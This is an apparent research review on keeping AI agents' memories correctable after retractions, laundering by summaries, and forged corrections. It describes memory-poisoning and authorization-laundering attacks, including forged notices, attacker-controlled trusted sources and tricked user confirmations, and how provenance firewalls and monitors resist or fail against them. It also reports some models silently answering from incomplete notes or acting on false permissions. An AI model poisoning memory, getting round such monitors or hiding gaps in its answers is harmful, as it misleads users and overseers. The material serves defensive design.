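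Gracia then tested five language models on 59 questions about serious errors in EU law, without giving them any documents. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 gave the erroneous one. In an experiment closer to what happens in an agent's memory, Gracia showed the models the erroneous and corrected passages together and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected passage 53.4% of the time, close to chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage came with its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the corrigendum, those four models chose correctly at least 99% of the time, while the smallest was correct 65% of the time.

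The labelled version was an easy test because the prompt explained that one passage came from a corrigendum, but it shows that the models could use that information once they had it. An agent faces the same problem when its memory holds two conflicting records and keeps only their text.

Gracia's work is strong evidence that uncorrected copies exist but weak evidence about how they affect models' answers. A legal model trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources was no more likely to favour the erroneous wording than the general model it was built from, so the wrong answers may have another cause. A single AI model did nearly all the reading and judging. Gracia also co-founded a company that sells related tools, but the data and scripts are public, so others can check them.

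### What language models know about retractions

A model could still be safe to use if it had learned about retractions from news reports and other sources. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this on three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline, using 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so there was a good chance that the data included news of the retractions.

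Given a paper's title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B classified it as not retracted in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B in 88%. The models often explained that the supplied text gave no sign of a retraction, so they may have searched the abstract for a notice without using what they had learned in training. They did have some information about retractions, since all three correctly flagged the same 14 papers, and unrelated guesses would have agreed on fewer than one. The detailed reasons they gave for retractions were usually wrong.

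Thelwall also gave the models the full text of 34,070 sound articles and got 55 false alarms. Almost half of the responses were missing or in an unusable format. Among the rest, the false alarm rate was 0.11%. A model that almost always answers "not retracted" will rarely raise a false alarm, so this low rate doesn't show that the models can tell sound articles from retracted ones.

Chatbots can also mistake sound papers for retracted ones. Konradin Metze and colleagues asked 21 chatbots to find the retracted papers in a list that included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. Retraction Watch reported in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* that the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, compared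 with about 4.5% of sound papers by other researchers named Boldt. The chatbots appear to have judged papers partly by their author's reputation, which is reasonable when nothing better is available but much less reliable than looking up the retraction notice.

Searching the web often failed to solve the problem in tests from 2025, even though retraction notices are public. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools, several of which retrieve papers when they answer. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for research, did not get all five right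 for any paper. SciSpace included the retracted paper without a warning in 8 of its 15 overviews.

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on databases that their makers don't update often enough. A test that MIT Technology Review ran in June 2025 fits this explanation. According to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database, the magazine asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus's cofounder said that until recently the company didn't have good retraction data in its search engine. Consensus has since added data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources.

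A tool can also find the notice but use it inconsistently. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots which study had reached a particular conclusion, using 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 47 of them. The retracted paper was the right answer to the question, so the failures were the 27 or so answers that didn't warn the user. Grok 3 mentioned 32 retractions. DeepSeek mostly invented its references, so it rarely had a retraction to mention.

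All these tests used models and tools from 2025 or earlier, most of them free versions, and newer systems may do much better. But even a newer model needs some way to connect the text it is given to the retraction notice. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, points out that users can upload PDFs to many research tools. If the file has no watermark or header marking it as retracted, the tool may treat it as sound, even when the tool's search index excludes retracted papers.

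### Retracted trials inside medical reviews

The most direct evidence on derived conclusions comes from systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question, and many reviews combine the results in a meta-analysis to produce a single estimate of a treatment's effect. Doctors and guideline committees use that estimate without going back to each trial, much as the clinic's agent uses its summary of antibiotic treatments.

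Xu and colleagues found 847 reviews that had pooled results from retracted trials. They reproduced 3,902 of the pooled estimates, then recalculated them without the retracted trials. After adjusting for overlap between reviews, they found that the direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of cases, for example from favouring a treatment to favouring its alternative. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and at least one of the two changed in 20.6%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7% of cases.

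Estimates based on only a few trials were the most fragile. In 5% of the affected meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted. One review had pooled eight trials on whether droperidol, an anti-nausea drug, causes dizziness, and all eight were retracted. A 2014 anaesthesia guideline cited that review in a passage calling the safety of such drugs well established. The passage may also rest on sound evidence, but a reader of the guideline cannot see that part of its support rested on retracted trials.

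Of the 847 reviews, 324 were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so a check before publication could have found the notice. The other 523 were published before any retraction, so they could only be corrected later. This seldom happens. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

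Xu and colleagues traced 68 reviews with seriously distorted results to 157 guideline documents. Some of those documents used other parts of the reviews, so they did not all necessarily give wrong advice. Earlier studies disagree about how much retracted papers distort pooled results. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing retracted papers made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it changed more than half of the results. An agent therefore has to recalculate a stored conclusion to find out whether it still holds without the retracted source, which is part of repairing derived memories.

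A claim can also lose its connection to the retracted paper. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that followed one retracted paper through two steps of citation. Of 161 papers in the second step, 23 relied on the retracted paper's findings without citing it directly, so a search for papers that cite it would miss all 23. This laundering needed no attacker, because each author cited only the source where they had read the claim.

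### How far the comparison with agent memory holds

Suppose the journal in the clinic example properly retracts the half-dose trial by labeling the article, publishing a notice and reporting the retraction to the public databases. The agent's store still holds its own unchanged copy of the finding. If that copy doesn't identify the article, the agent can't look up whether the journal has retracted it. The retraction also leaves researchers' old PDFs and models trained on peS2o unchanged. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that only 98 of 120 retracted papers had a clear label on at least one public copy.

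An agent that checks a source only before storing a claim would catch a retraction that has already happened but miss one that comes later. Most of the affected reviews came out before the first retraction. Likewise, the check would not flag the agent's summary and dosing recommendation, which it wrote while the trial was still in good standing.

An agent's developer has one big advantage over a journal. A journal cannot edit the PDFs that readers have saved, but the developer controls the whole memory store and can search it, recheck the sources on a schedule and mark what has changed. The correction rate in science is low partly because nobody controls all the copies, so 5% is not a good forecast for a well-built memory.

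These studies are also not evidence about provenance ceilings, because they mostly concern notices that readers never saw, while a ceiling acts on messages the agent has already received. A genuine retraction comes from the journal, so a ceiling would let it count at the journal's full rank. The citation figures don't measure how often a ceiling would block a true correction.

Citing a claim is also different from acting on it. A historian can cite a retracted paper to explain why people once believed it, but an agent usually retrieves a record to act on it. A single uncorrected dosing record could therefore affect every patient the agent is asked about, whereas a careless citation in a paper's introduction may do no harm.

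Hardly anyone forges retraction notices, and none of these studies tested what would happen if someone did. Their lesson is that notices should reach more readers and take effect more easily, but in an agent's memory those changes would also help an attacker who forges a notice.

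## What to record so that a memory can be corrected later

Suppose the clinic's agent stored the half-dose trial as a single line:

> Half the usual dose of the antibiotic works as well as the full dose.

This record would be bad even if the trial were sound. When the journal retracts the article, nothing connects the retraction notice to this line. The agent cannot look up the article, redo its arithmetic or find the treatment summary it wrote from the line. The agent can make a correction only if it has already saved the necessary information, which is easiest to do while the article is still open.

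### Seven fields

A better record has seven fields. Here they are for the same trial, with invented dates and patient counts.

| Field | Entry for the half-dose trial | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In one trial of adults with this infection, half the usual dose cured about as many patients as the full dose | The agent can't tell whether a correction concerns this finding or a similar one |
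| Original source | The article's permanent identifier, version 1 | The agent can't look up a retraction or check that a withdrawal is genuine |
| Channel | The journal's own website, as logged by the software that fetched the page | The system can't set a provenance ceiling |
| Time | Published 3 March, stored 10 March, source last checked 10 March | The system can't schedule new checks or tell an outdated claim from one that was always wrong |
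| Evidence | Half dose: 172 of 200 cured. Full dose: 174 of 200 cured. Link to the results table | The agent can't recalculate the finding |
| Derived from | No earlier memory (the treatment summary has this record's number here) | The agent can't find the conclusions that rest on an error |
| Status | Active | The agent goes on using a claim after its withdrawal |

The original source and the channel can differ. If the agent reads about the trial in a press release, the source is the article and the channel is the press office's website. Recording both helps the agent decide how far to trust the copy and avoid counting one trial twice.

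The version of a source matters because a journal can correct an article without changing its identifier. *MemShift* (2026) compares three formats for moving memories between systems and finds that only one can record a source document's version. That format makes the field optional and has no rule for what should happen when the version changes.

The agent should fill in "derived from" when it draws the conclusion, because it has the premises in view then. A later notice may name only a premise, and the agent needs this record to find the conclusion that depended on it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested agents that publish items such as software packages after checking them. When something an item depended on had failed, agents with an ordinary memory still published the item 62% of the time, compared with 0.3% for agents whose memory recorded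 the dependencies. The 0.3% rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when users mentioned the dependencies in a different session from the check, which made them harder to capture.

A correction should change the status but not the links. As *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out, replacing a source with a newer version doesn't change the fact that the agent derived a memory from the old one on a certain day. Marking the half-dose record as revoked is also safer than deleting it, because after a deletion the agent could find an old PDF of the trial and store the finding again as new.

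In their survey of ways to record what agents do, Wang and colleagues also ask that each memory record which agent wrote it and by what operation, such as copying or summarizing. A developer who discovers a faulty summarizer could then find every memory it wrote.

A model that fills in these fields by itself will leave gaps. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories from two collections and the passages the writing model had cited for them. The cited passages did not adequately support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. Searching the earlier conversation turned up adequate support for about 60% of these unsupported memories. Linking a record to the whole session or article is therefore safer than keeping only the sentences the model picked out. About a fifth of all the memories still lacked support after the search, and better links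 would not have fixed those.

### A conclusion without its evidence

Summaries tend to keep the conclusion and drop the evidence. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested whether a model can still use a correction once the evidence is gone. In one test problem, 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2 come to $46. Kwon wrongly told the model that the pens came to $27, which led it to a total of $55, and then had it reuse the wrong figure for several turns. In a new session, the model saw only a short note carried over from the first, the question, and the correction "the pens subtotal is wrong, recheck that", which points to the error without giving the answer.

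Kwon compared notes that kept the price list and dropped the total with notes that kept the wrong total and dropped the price list. Under the heaviest compression, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, found the right answer 99% of the time with the price list, and the much stronger Grok 4.3 always found it. With only the wrong total, neither model ever did. Padding that note with filler to at least the length of the other made no difference, so the gap came from the notes' content. The gap was smaller on logic puzzles, because the worse note still contained a clue. Grok solved 50% of them with that note and 96% with the full set of clues.

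The clinic's agent could face the same problem if a statistician pointed out that the trial had counted as cured 30 patients who dropped out of the half-dose group. If the agent had stored the patient counts, it could move those 30 out of the cured column, which would lower the half-dose cure rate from 86% to 71%. With only the one-line record, it couldn't tell how much the mistake matters.

Kwon tested the claim in the paper's subtitle, "A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One", where a lossy memory is one that lost its evidence in compression. With a blank note, Llama and Grok both declined to answer every problem. With the old, wrong total in the note, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 57%. The total gave the models a wrong answer to repeat and did not help them find the right one.

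The claim needs qualification. Of eight models that Kwon tested on arithmetic, four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either note, but only when they could reply in free text. When the same four had to fill in a required number field, as in many software tools, they entered the old wrong total from the note in 72% to 100% of trials. With a blank note, they sometimes made up a number, but never the old total. A tool that lets the agent enter "unknown" would avoid much of this harm. Kwon also notes that an old total can still serve as a rough estimate, so the claim applies only to recovering the exact answer.

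Kwon also tested customer-service tasks in which the agent had to fix a wrong product exchange. Across eight models, notes that kept the customer's original request led to the right action 76% of the time, compared with 6% for notes that kept only the mistaken exchange. Some weak models took wrong actions even with a blank note, so an empty memory was not clearly safer here. The advantage of keeping the source is therefore better established than the claim that an empty memory is safer. However, most of the test problems had short, tidy sources, while the evidence behind a medical trial is long and messy.

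### How a summary launders a claim

A summary can also change how certain a claim seems and whose claim it appears to be. People make similar mistakes. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) cites research showing that people confuse what others told them with what they saw, and that a doubtful claim can still influence them after they forget where they heard it.

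*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on a casual second-hand remark that someone called Alice was now an administrator. Both products turned all five wordings of the remark into a flat statement of fact. A store that kept each message word for word did this with none of them. When an agent that controls access to files read the mem0 version, it granted every request that the false clearance would have covered.

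Kwon then varied the wording of the stored claim and found that the agents responded to how sure it sounded and hardly at all to the source it named. A flat statement led most models to wrongly grant 81% of requests, whether it cited no source or a forged "system of record". Adding "probably" cut the rate to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models.

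This can happen without an attacker. In one version, Alice really was an administrator when the products stored the remark, but she lost the role during a session that the agent never saw. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the session containing the original remark also mentioned the change, both products updated the record and the agent made no wrong grants. The half-dose trial is like the first version because the journal retracts it long after the agent stored it. Kwon built these scenarios by hand, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in real use.

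In Kwon's test, telling the summarizing model to keep expressions of doubt reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that speakers had good reason to be sure of. An attacker can get around this by writing confidently. Doubts may also disappear later, when the system summarizes its own summaries. Liu and Zhao found that the share of memories misstating whether an event was planned, uncertain or complete rose from 15.8% to 78.1% over four rounds of rewriting with one model and from 12.0% to 92.6% with another. Other things also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole rise, but the result is still a good reason to write each new summary from the original text instead of the last summary.

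A summary can also record an outside claim as the user's own preference. If a blog recommends that clinics switch to half doses, the summary might contain "the clinic prefers half doses". In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built AuthMem-Bench, a set of 350 pairs of conversations, to measure this. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user makes it, and in the other it comes from another source, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion.

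Seven models wrote memories from these conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from real products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some outside claims were recorded as the user's own facts, preferences or decisions, and the remaining combination avoided this only by storing no outside claims. The average rate was 17.8%, which is fairly low mainly because the models left out 74% of the outside claims. With one basic set of instructions, the rate was 21.6%. It rose to 55.8% when Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, then fell to 9.9% when the instructions also said to preserve who had made it and whether the user had agreed.

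The agents could not undo the damage afterwards. When given memories with no trace of their source, they took an action in 50.3% of cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of cases where the user had authorized it, so they could not tell the two situations apart.

A remembered permission can change in the same way. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, gave agents ordinary office histories with no attacker. In one, a manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrows this to lunches. A purchasing system later lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the agent records the listing in its memory as a new permission. When agents updated a structured memory session by session, the memory contained a false permission for as many as 45.4% of the requests they should have refused.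 Agents acted on a false permission 99.0% of the time. After the researchers replaced the false memories with correct ones, the same requests led to a wrong action in 1 of 390 trials.

Keeping the original history makes this kind of error easier to repair. Agents took 27.7% of the forbidden actions on average when they updated a structured memory step by step, but 4.3% when they rebuilt it from the full history every three sessions, with no loss of legitimate work. Rebuilding used up to three times as much input text. Its benefit may also be short-lived, because in one small test two ordinary updates after a rebuild raised the rate to 48.1%.

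### Why a laundered error is harder to correct

Laundering can raise both scores that Singh's ceiling compares, one for wording and one for the channel. Removing "I think" raises the wording score, and attributing a blog's claim to the clinic's staff raises the channel score. The ceiling still works as designed, but the higher scores give the error more weight than its origin justifies.

Suppose a blog with a trust of 0.6 states flatly that half the dose works. An undecided agent would then put the odds at 1.5 to 1 in favor of this error. If a second blog with the same trust says the opposite, the odds return to even. Now suppose a summary misattributes the first post to the clinic's own staff, who have a trust of 0.9. The odds for the error start at 9 to 1, and the second blog only lowers them to 6 to 1. It would take six such corrections for the agent to favor the truth.

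Laundering also makes the agent look for a correction in the wrong place. If the record attributes the half dose to a journal, the agent can check the journal for a retraction. If the record contains only "the clinic prefers half doses", a retraction would seem irrelevant, and the agent would wait for the clinic to change its preference.

### Letting the platform keep the source label

One remedy is to stop the model from labeling the sources of its own memories. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, a layer of software between an agent's memory and its tools. The model writes only the text of each memory. The platform, meaning the software that runs the agent, records the source, its trust level and any rewriting. Writing "user-confirmed" in the text has no effect unless the platform logged a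 real confirmation, such as a click.

The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A claim gets the lowest level among the sources that support it, however the model words the claim. If a trusted tool repeats a claim from a web page, the claim therefore gets the page's level, not the tool's. A claim's level can rise only through an event that the platform records, such as the user approving a particular action.

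Before the agent acts, the firewall finds the memories that supplied the details of the action, such as a recipient or a file name. If several memories could have supplied a detail, it goes by the trust level of the least trusted one. It then compares that trust level with the action's risk. External content is enough for looking something up, but sending a message, buying something or changing a password requires the user's confirmation. The clinic's agent could mention a website's half-dose claim in a draft but could not send a prescription based on that claim alone.

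Without the firewall, attacks succeeded in 93.3% of one set of test cases, which used memories written by the model Qwen2.5-14B. With it, no unauthorized high-risk action went through in any test with intact labels, including one based on 3,680 web pages. In the main tests, every legitimate action the user had confirmed still went through. The check before the action is essential. When Xu and colleagues wrote the source into the memory's text but left out the check, attacks still succeeded 96.7% of the time with one small model.

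The firewall got a perfect score because every attack relied on outside content to trigger a high-risk action that the user had not confirmed, and the firewall blocks all such actions by rule. The tests show that the labels are kept through summarizing and reach the check, but not that the firewall can recognize a false claim.

The method also assumes that the platform's labels are correct and that users mean what they confirm. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source labels, attacks still failed, but the success rate of legitimate actions dropped to 81.4%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they marked 10% of actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. An attacker who tricks a user into confirming an action would get past the firewall.

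AuthMem-Bench offers some independent support for separate labels. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced forbidden actions only from 50.3% to 40.5%, while leaving the source out of the text and putting a correct label in its own field reduced them to 5.8%. Zhan and colleagues also tested automatic labeling, in which a model picked the message that best supported each memory and a fixed rule set the label based on that message's sender. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about as much legitimate work as before.

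Simpler uses of source labels can have much bigger drawbacks. Cerruti and colleagues tried discarding any permission record that cited someone without the power to grant permissions. This cut forbidden actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, because many valid records also cited a colleague without that power. Some false permissions survived because a record can name the right manager but misstate the permission's limits. For the half-dose trial, a source label would stop the error from gaining rank and show the agent where to look for a withdrawal, but it wouldn't give a true correction from a blog any more weight.

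### What sources cost and what to keep when space is short

Storing an agent's original sources takes little space, and the agent doesn't have to reread them for every question. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a memory that links each summary to the original pages of a conversation log and opens those pages only when the summaries aren't enough to answer a question. On one standard test, TierMem reached 85.1% accuracy with about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and 7 seconds per question. Always reading the original pages gave 87.3% with about 7,400 tokens and 17 seconds, while using the summaries alone gave 75.5%.

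Privacy is a harder problem, because a full log of a clinic's sessions would contain patients' names and symptoms. Anyone who broke into the memory would get the conversations as well as the conclusions drawn from them. In many situations, European Union law also lets people demand that their personal data be erased, which is hard to reconcile with TierMem's unalterable log.

A developer can reduce the conflict by putting personal text in a separate store that allows deletion and keeping only a random identifier, a date and a status in the permanent log. Even then, once a source is deleted, the agent can no longer recheck the memories that came from it. Some of those memories may also have to be deleted, because a conclusion such as "this patient is allergic to penicillin" is itself personal data. These problems don't arise for the half-dose article, which is public and names no patients.

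When space is short, the agent should drop the conclusion before the evidence, because it can work out the conclusion again. It may need all of the evidence to do so. In Kwon's arithmetic tests, the models found the right total 88% of the time when the whole price list fitted into the note, but never when even one item was missing. Claude Opus 4.8 added up the remaining items and gave the result without a warning in all 96 trials.

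Adding a line that stated how many of the original items the note contained led Opus to point out the gap or decline to answer in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 6. A check in code is more reliable. Before storing a shortened note, the system can calculate the answer once from the note and once from the full source, then compare the results. This caught all 456 incomplete notes in Kwon's tests, though it only works when code can calculate the answer.

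A model also has to decide which details count as evidence. Kwon had a cheap model compress long sessions in which one unremarkable rule, such as a rate or an exemption, determined the answer. When Kwon asked for an ordinary summary, later corrections succeeded 46% of the time when space was generous and never when it was tightest. When Kwon asked for whatever a reader would need to redo the calculation, the success rate stayed between 56% and 82%.

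For a published article, the identifier should be the last thing to go, since it takes up little room and leads to both the full text and any retraction notice. A web page or a conversation may disappear, so the agent needs to save the relevant passage itself. Under a tight limit, the text of the half-dose record could shrink to this, with the channel label kept separately by the platform:

> [Article identifier], version 1. Adults. Cured: half dose 172/200, full dose 174/200. 2 of 9 results kept. Checked 10 March. Active.

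## Deciding who may overrule a trusted memory

The clinic's agent has stored the article's identifier, so it can look up the article when a blog says that the half-dose trial is no longer valid. It also needs a rule for who can change the record's status from active to revoked. Letting anyone change it would allow an attacker to revoke true claims by inventing corrections. But if only a higher-ranked source can change it, the agent may keep a false claim from a top-ranked journal forever.

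A correction can reasonably overrule a trusted memory on any of three grounds:

| Ground | What it shows | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original source withdraws its claim | The source no longer stands behind it | A lookup on the source's own channel | The source is slow, has disappeared or has lost control of its channel |
| Independent trusted sources agree | Separate evidence contradicts the claim | Finding such sources and checking their independence | They share a hidden origin, or there aren't enough of them |
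| An authorized person confirms the change | Someone accountable accepts it | An interruption | The person is careless or doesn't know the answer |

### Theories that let an agent refuse new information

Belief revision, a field shared by philosophy and computer science, studies how a set of beliefs should change. Its dominant theory, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on a belief set K, which contains some sentences and everything that follows from them:

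- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever contradicts it. It amounts to contracting by "not p" and then expanding by p.

In AGM, revising by p always succeeds, so the agent ends up believing p no matter who said it. An agent that worked this way would believe the blog post, and then any lie that contradicted it. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists this among the standard criticisms of the theory. It lists another that matters for memory, which is that K doesn't record where a sentence came from or whether the agent derived it from something else.

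Contraction is the right model for a withdrawal. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) explains that contraction removes a belief without adding its opposite.

AGM's version of contraction has a flaw that could bring back a withdrawn claim. In the encyclopedia's example, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book was a novel and stops believing she had any children. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under AGM's "recovery" rule, the reader would again believe in both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence for them was a novel. Similarly, a new trial showing that some reduced dose works should not revive the retracted finding about half the dose.

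In *Credibility Limited Revision* (2001), Hansson, Fermé and colleagues dropped the rule that an agent must always accept new information. Their agent revises its beliefs as in AGM if the new sentence belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise changes nothing. In one version, the agent has core beliefs, and a sentence is credible only if it doesn't contradict them. A designer who made the half-dose finding a core belief would make it permanent, whatever the journal later did.

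The theory doesn't specify what belongs in C, so the designer has to decide. Credibility in the theory also depends only on the sentence, so "the half-dose trial no longer stands" is either credible or not, whoever says it. If a memory ranks sources, C must depend on the speaker as well.

In *Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, Garapa adds a middle level for messages that are too weak to believe but strong enough to raise doubt. The agent drops any belief that such a message contradicts but doesn't adopt the message itself. This might suit a worrying report from a fairly reliable source. It would also help an attacker who only wants the agent to forget something true, because raising doubt would be enough.

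### When a source takes back its own claim

A source should be able to withdraw its own claim whatever its rank. A provenance ceiling limits how much belief a source can add, but there is no good reason to limit how much of that belief it can later remove. A low-ranked blog can withdraw its own post, just as a journal can retract its own article, but neither can withdraw the other's claims.

The agent must check that the withdrawal comes from the source. Louck requires a system to identify a trusted channel by something such as an authenticated connection or a signed response, never by the message's description of itself. In the clinic, the agent would take the article's identifier from its own record, open the article's page on the journal's site and check that the notice names the same article. It shouldn't follow a link in the blog post, since that could lead to a copy of the site with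 a forged notice.

This check can only confirm a withdrawal that has already happened. Since journals often take more than a year to retract a flawed trial, the lack of a notice is weak evidence that a finding is sound. Some sources never withdraw anything, and others disappear. If a blogger lets a web address lapse, its new owner could "withdraw" the blogger's true claims.

An attacker who takes over the journal's site could make the agent revoke every claim that rests on that journal alone. Claims with other support would survive, which limits the damage. A designer could limit it further by having the agent ask a person when a source withdraws many claims at once.

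The journal's right to withdraw doesn't cover any new claims in the notice, so the agent should weigh those separately. The encyclopedia describes a formal counterpart called selective revision, in which an agent accepts only part of a message.

### How TMA-NM gives an untrusted claim more authority

If the original source stays silent, the agent can look for support elsewhere. Louck has worked out detailed rules for this in a design called TMA-NM, short for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". It aims to stop untrusted memories from causing consequential actions, such as payments, changes to settings or the sending of data. A monitor outside the language model applies the rules in five steps:

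1. When the agent stores an item, the monitor labels its origin as the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Items from the user and trusted tools can drive actions. The agent's own notes can only inform answers, and untrusted items have no authority at all.
2. Derived items inherit the lowest trust among their sources. A trusted tool's output also counts as untrusted if any of the tool's inputs were untrusted.
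3. Before a consequential action, the monitor picks out the value that matters, such as the recipient of a payment. If no untrusted memory pushed the agent towards that value, the action goes ahead.
4. If an untrusted memory did, at least two independent trusted sources must support the same value. Louck calls this elevation. Otherwise, the user must freshly authorize that exact action. The authorization works once and becomes void if anything about the action changes.
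5. The monitor logs each decision in a chain of hashes, so that a later edit to the log would show.

Louck proved three theorems about these rules with TLC, a program that visits every state a small model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two independent sources. A violation occurs when an untrusted item causes a consequential action without elevation or a fresh authorization.

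- **Insufficiency.** A gate that judges a memory by its content, or by a history that rewriting can break, allows a violation. In TLC's example, the agent stores an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase.
- **Necessity.** If the monitor doesn't fix the origin label at writing, the model can reach a violation.
- **Sufficiency.** With fixed labels and the elevation rule, none of the model's 3,270 reachable states contains a violation.

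The necessity theorem shows that this design needs its labels, but not that every possible design needs them. Louck extended the sufficiency theorem to larger memories by using TLC to check that no single step can break the rule, then arguing by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference. The theorems also assume that the monitor labels every channel correctly.

Louck then tested the rules on eight language models. Laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a defense that scores each memory's content, which was no better than having no defense. They succeeded 47% of the time against a defense that tracks how memories derive from one another, and never against TMA-NM. The other two defenses did stop direct attacks, which succeeded 84% of the time on an undefended agent.

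Removing elevation left attack success at zero but cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 96% to 77%. This is good evidence that a memory needs some way to overrule its own labels.

The perfect score follows largely from the rule itself, as with the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. Louck also built the competing defenses. One of them treated everything in memory as trusted, and Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that this defense's failure doesn't show that every system of its type would fail.

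### Counting only independent sources

Elevation depends on the two sources being independent. Louck requires them to have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared upstream data source. The monitor records each source's domain, meaning the organization or provider behind it, and counts sources in the same domain as one.

Louck tested this on three models by letting the attacker control some of the trusted sources:

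| Sources the attacker controls | Sources required | Attack success, simple count | Attack success, counting by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 0% | 0% |
| Two in the same domain | Two | 67% | 0% |
| Two in separate domains | Two | 67% | 67% |
| Two in separate domains | Three | 0% | 0% |

Requiring more sources makes the agent safer but sends more legitimate actions to the user for confirmation. Louck suggests two sources for routine actions that the user can undo, three or more for large or irreversible ones, and a fresh authorization from the user for the most serious. A change to a patient's dose probably belongs in the last group.

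Counting sources by domain catches only the connections that the monitor has on record. The monitor also has to compare the original source in each record, so that it doesn't count one trial several times when different organizations report it. Corrections need the same check, since five news sites that repeat one statistician's complaint count as one source.

Whether two sources are independent also depends on the claim. PubMed and the Retraction Watch database may both list the half-dose trial as retracted because both copied the journal's notice. That shared origin doesn't matter if the claim is that the journal retracted the trial, because only the journal can do that, and checking both databases protects against a mistake or a break-in at one of them. But the second listing adds no evidence that half the dose doesn't work. The agent would need separate evidence for that, such as another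 trial.

Often there won't be a second independent source. Few people outside the research team have seen a trial's raw data, and a new trial can take years. Louck acknowledges that nobody has measured how often two independent trusted sources exist for an ordinary action. When they don't, TMA-NM asks the user.

### What it costs to ask a person

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the burden of asking the user, with six current models in a simulated back office. Over 60 sessions, the agent handled tasks such as paying suppliers. Some true details, such as a supplier's new bank account, arrived only in outside documents, and the agent needed the user's confirmation before acting on them.

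Even with no attacker, the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user fell from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. Each outside fact required one exchange with the user, the first time a request depended on it, because the memory then kept the answer as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grew with the number of facts, not requests. Corrections to trusted memories should be rarer than new facts, so asking the user about each correction would probably require fewer exchanges, unless an attacker sends many false corrections.

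The user's answers also need protection. In a version without enforced rules, the system merged them with untrusted notes on the same topic, and the merged record took the lower trust label and an expiry date. The models then asked again for details the user had already supplied, which accounted for 80 of 155 exchanges with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A careless user can let an attack through. With Llama 4 Maverick, 4.7% of planted items succeeded when the simulated user approved one bad request in ten, and 15.3% succeeded when the user approved half of them. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5.5 at any tested rate, because it never proposed acting on an untrusted detail.

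Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer. A real user may not know it, or may look it up in the same email that was used to plant the false value. Confirmation adds evidence only if the person checks something the agent hasn't already seen. If a clinic manager revokes the half-dose record after reading the same blog post the agent read, the correction gains authority but no new evidence.

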